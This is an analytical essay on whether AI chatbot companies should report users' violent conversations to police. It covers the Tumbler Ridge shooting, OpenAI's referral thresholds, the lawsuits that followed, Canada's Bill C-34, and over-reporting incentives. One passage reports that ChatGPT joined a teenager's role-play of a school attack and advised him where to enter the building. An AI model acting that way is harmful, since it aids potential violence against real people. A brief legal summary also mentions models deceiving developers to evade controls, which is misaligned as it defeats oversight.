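The harm that is hardest to measure is to people who are never reported. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may stop talking about them if the police might read the conversation. Roughly 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a slight deterrent effect would silence many people. Whether they would be worse off depends on how well the chatbot would have responded and whether they would talk to anyone else.

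A company can also contact someone other than the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it bans their child for violent threats or acts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and whether the child is in trouble. But the notice only reaches parents with linked accounts, and it could be dangerous if the parent is the intended victim.

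### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Reports of nine deaths include the attacker. Van Dort dates the shooting to February 12, but Canadian news reports consistently give February 10.

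OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for a referral to the police.

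About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort. Some of them saw the user's descriptions of gun violence, written over several days, as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, according to Mint's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The automated screen and the first human review had therefore both worked, and the failure came at the last threshold.

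The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, since it happened eight months later. But the police or a health service could have used those months, so imminence is a poor condition for deciding whether anyone should look into a person at all, though it is a sensible one for sending armed officers to a house that night.

The ban also meant that nobody was monitoring the attacker. She opened a second account. Although OpenAI had a system for detecting repeat offenders, it discovered this account only after the police had released her name. It then shared the account with the police.

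A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have had to identify the user, find grounds to act and stay involved for months. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its current rules, and Altman later apologized for not alerting the police.

### What changed in the criteria

Gizmodo's 2025 article *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* described an OpenAI rule that let reviewers report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. The revised criteria allow for users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

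The standard is still an imminent and credible risk, so what OpenAI has relaxed is the evidence it expects to see in the conversation. That could make a large difference because, as with mandatory signs, a rule that requires several details at once catches far fewer dangerous people than one that accepts any of them. (OpenAI hasn't published how its old rule weighed target, means and timing.)

O'Leary said this revision began several months before her letter, possibly before the attack. When a company loosens its referral rule, it should apply the new rule to accounts it has already banned, as long as it still has the text. These accounts are far fewer than new conversations, and reviewers have already judged them serious.

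OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement seem to have risen steeply. Mint reports about 15 to 30 a year under the earlier practice. OpenAI's own figure for the third quarter of 2026 is more than 200 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), which is an annual rate of more than 800, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. The two figures may not count the same things, and OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

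### The argument inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had disagreed about the threshold before the attack. In the summer of 2025, according to Mint, employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met and went through about ten cases to settle the criteria. The investigators wanted far more referrals. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, wanted more privacy for users, and the company cited the distress that an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family.

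Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI had contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It decided not to report a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school. He had uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT joined in the role-play and advised him on where to enter the building.

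As far as employees know, the Texas teenager has never attacked anyone. That is weak support for making fewer referrals, even if it could mean a family was spared a frightening visit, because most people who look dangerous never commit an attack. Even a correct rule would refer many people who would never attack anyone. His conversation included a gun, a real building and real people, and it is hard to see what further evidence a workable rule could require. The strongest argument for referring him is that the police could check things OpenAI couldn't, such as whether the gun was his and whether the school already had concerns.

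The privacy argument is stronger when a conversation contains only violent fantasy, because the company would be disclosing someone's thoughts and officers might find nothing to verify.

Referrals can lead to action when the target is clear. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT his plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that cites the German newspaper *Bild*. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. The account is secondhand, and nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan.

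### An invented example of a looser rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a looser rule the company refers 10,000 accounts a year, and five of them belong to people who would otherwise carry out an attack. For each future attacker it finds, the company also refers 1,999 accounts of people who would not have attacked anyone. The cause is the low base rate, as it was for flags.

The average doesn't show how much the extra referrals add. If a strict rule would have found two of the five attackers with 30 referrals, the looser rule finds the other three with 9,970 more, or about 3,300 referrals for each additional attacker.

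If the police stop half of the attackers reported to them, the looser rule requires 4,000 referrals for each attack prevented. At $5,000 per referral for police time and harm to the person visited, that comes to $20 million. Many people would accept that cost to prevent an attack that kills eight. They might change their minds if one visit in several thousand ended in a death, or if the rule discouraged large numbers of distressed people from seeking help.

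To replace the invented numbers, a company and the police would need to know:

- how many referred accounts the police could trace to a person and investigate
- how often they found a weapon, a plan or an intended victim
- how many known attackers had used the product, and whether the company had referred, banned or missed them
- how many visits led to injury or to a complaint the police upheld
- whether users stopped raising violent or suicidal thoughts after the rule changed.

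None of these questions can be answered from OpenAI's figure of over 200 referrals. Some of the answers would also be hard to interpret. If the police stop someone, no attack follows, so a successful referral can look like a false positive. Counting what investigators found is therefore better than counting later attacks. Past misses are easier to study, because a company can search its records whenever the police name an attacker. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account this way.

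### Lawsuits over not reporting

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on April 29, 2026. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* lists claims of negligence, product liability and breaches of California's business code. The families allege that the safety team urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, and that the leaders feared that doing so would set a precedent obliging them to report every user planning violence.

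The families chose California largely because of the damages available. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) cites their lawyers as saying that Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that parents of a wrongfully killed child often recover nothing under British Columbia's law. The mother of one injured girl had already sued in the province, but her lawyers dropped that case in favour of a new one in California.

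In early September another 30 plaintiffs sued OpenAI, including students and teachers who had witnessed the shooting. This brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation.

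On September 18, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argued that they belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases concern the province's policing, mental health care and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is reasonable about where the evidence is. If the court agrees, the families would probably also return to the damages rules they had gone to California to avoid.

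If the families win, every AI company will have a financial reason to report more. Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent and would have broken no US law. The US Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a provider to disclose messages when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. A company that reports too much in good faith therefore risks little.

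### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, partly in response to the shooting. The bill would create a digital safety regulator and give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed an intention to commit an act that could cause death or serious injury, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.

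The chatbot provisions do not expressly require companies to tell the police. Companies would have to give the regulator the criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. A published version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. The government could add further measures for these situations by regulation, so a duty to report might come later.

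Disclosure of this kind would answer some of the questions above, and it intrudes less than compulsory reporting. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had urged the government to regulate chatbots but warned that a reporting-first approach would raise privacy concerns and neglect how companies design the product. Geist pointed out that an earlier online harms bill deliberately exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

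Critics disagree about whether the bill does too little or too much. Academics quoted in CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* doubted that such an undeveloped law would be useful. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in The Epoch Times, predicts that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to disclose more conversations to the police. The penalties don't apply to failing to notify the police, so the prediction depends on future regulations and on how cautious company lawyers are. Publishing the counts could also increase disclosures, because a company with an unusually low number may look negligent.

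The bill still has to pass both houses. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that the House of Commons heritage committee would hold at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. The committee was hearing witnesses on November 19, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Officials estimated in June that passage could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months, so the bill would take effect around the end of 2028.

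### Duties that leave little discretion

Other laws already require companies to report certain things, whether or not they think a report would help. Their triggers and deadlines differ widely:

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child protection law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
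| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | The state | 72 hours |
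| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

The US child protection law leaves companies the least room for judgement. Van Dort notes fines of up to $850,000 for the largest providers, with higher fines for repeated violations. But the law doesn't require companies to search for child sexual abuse material. One reason is that US courts might treat a company that searches on the government's orders as an agent of the police and apply the same constitutional limits to it.

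OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national center under this duty in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals in the third quarter. The count overstates the number of people involved, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or image and also counts supplementary reports.

A similar duty to report threats would be harder to apply. Abuse material is illegal in itself, and software can match a known image against a database. A threat matters because of what may happen next, which reviewers can only infer from the user's words.

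California's law concerns incidents involving the model, not warnings about its users. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if someone is injured or killed, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A user who describes gun violence to a chatbot fits none of these categories. Even the Hugging Face intrusion might be reportable only under the deception clause, because nobody was physically hurt.

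The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a person's death. Under a voluntary code of practice, "without undue delay" means within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports can help regulators prevent later incidents, but companies file them after the harm has happened.

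Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to warn. It applies when a company suspects that a crime is likely, even if the crime is not imminent. However, the article was written for hosting services, which store content for users, and it is less clear how it applies to a private exchange with a chatbot.

### When penalties produce too many reports

For decades, US banks have had to report transactions they suspect involve money laundering or certain other crimes, and authorities can fine them for failing to do so. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modelled what happens when those fines become too high.

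In the model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, but it can't prove what it knows. The government has limited resources and uses the reports to decide what to investigate. A simplified version of the bank's decision resembles the cost rule for thresholds. If p is the probability that a transaction is criminal, c the cost of filing a report, F the fine for staying silent about a crime, and d the chance that the authorities discover the crime and impose the fine, the bank files when

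p > c / (d × F)

As F rises, the bank reports weaker suspicions because it fears punishment for failing to report. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the government learns as little as if the bank had reported nothing.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that faces lawsuits. Suppose a referral costs $500, and the company has a 50% chance of having to pay damages if it fails to refer someone who later attacks. If the damages are $50 million, it should refer any user whose chance of attacking exceeds one in 50,000. A lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge families has said they are likely to ask a jury for at least $1 billion. Damages of $1 billion would lower the cut-off to one in a million, which might cover a large share of the people who write about violence.

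So many referrals could leave the public less safe. In the invented example, the looser rule produces 10,000 referrals a year, including five attackers. If the police can investigate 10,000 referrals a year, they will find all five. But if fear of lawsuits raises the number of referrals to a million, including ten attackers, and the police choose 10,000 at random, they will find one attacker every ten years on average.

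That result depends on the police being unable to tell strong referrals from weak ones. Takáts's argument is weaker when a company sends the conversation and its own assessment of urgency with the report, because the police could then start with the worst cases. But a company afraid of being wrong may mark too many cases urgent, and then the police again can't tell which referrals are strong.

The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts found US data consistent with his model. After penalties rose, reports multiplied, but money-laundering prosecutions did not keep pace. In the 2000s, the US agency that receives the reports also complained of "defensive filing" by banks protecting themselves. But prosecutions may have lagged for other reasons, such as a shift of investigators to terrorism after 2001.

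However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Oversight on Banks' Suspicious Transaction Reporting* that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections without a fall in quality. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) that 72% of the law enforcement staff it surveyed had used banks' reports in their investigations. A report that prompts no inquiry when it arrives may still help an investigator who searches for a name years later. This is a real benefit in financial crime, but it is a poor reason to store the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

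Child protection is a closer comparison because the reports come from technology companies. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in a Stanford study of the US reporting system, found that the volume of reports overwhelmed police, who struggled to pick out those most likely to lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked the information police needed to act on them. The study suggests that a duty to report needs standards for what a report contains, though it doesn't show that fewer reports would have protected more children.

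Takáts proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to give them a reason to hold back weak ones. A fee for warning the police about a possible killer would be hard to defend in public. A regulator could get some of the same effect by penalizing a company for ignoring its own written procedure rather than for each attacker it fails to predict. Publishing how often each company's referrals lead the police to real evidence could also help.

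Van Dort would have companies send threats to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. This could spare companies a judgement they are badly placed to make, and the experts would see cases from many companies. However, the tipline should receive only cases that a company's reviewers have already examined. Van Dort suggests sending it content flagged by the companies' algorithms, but the first classifier in the running example would send it about 3.7 million flags a year.
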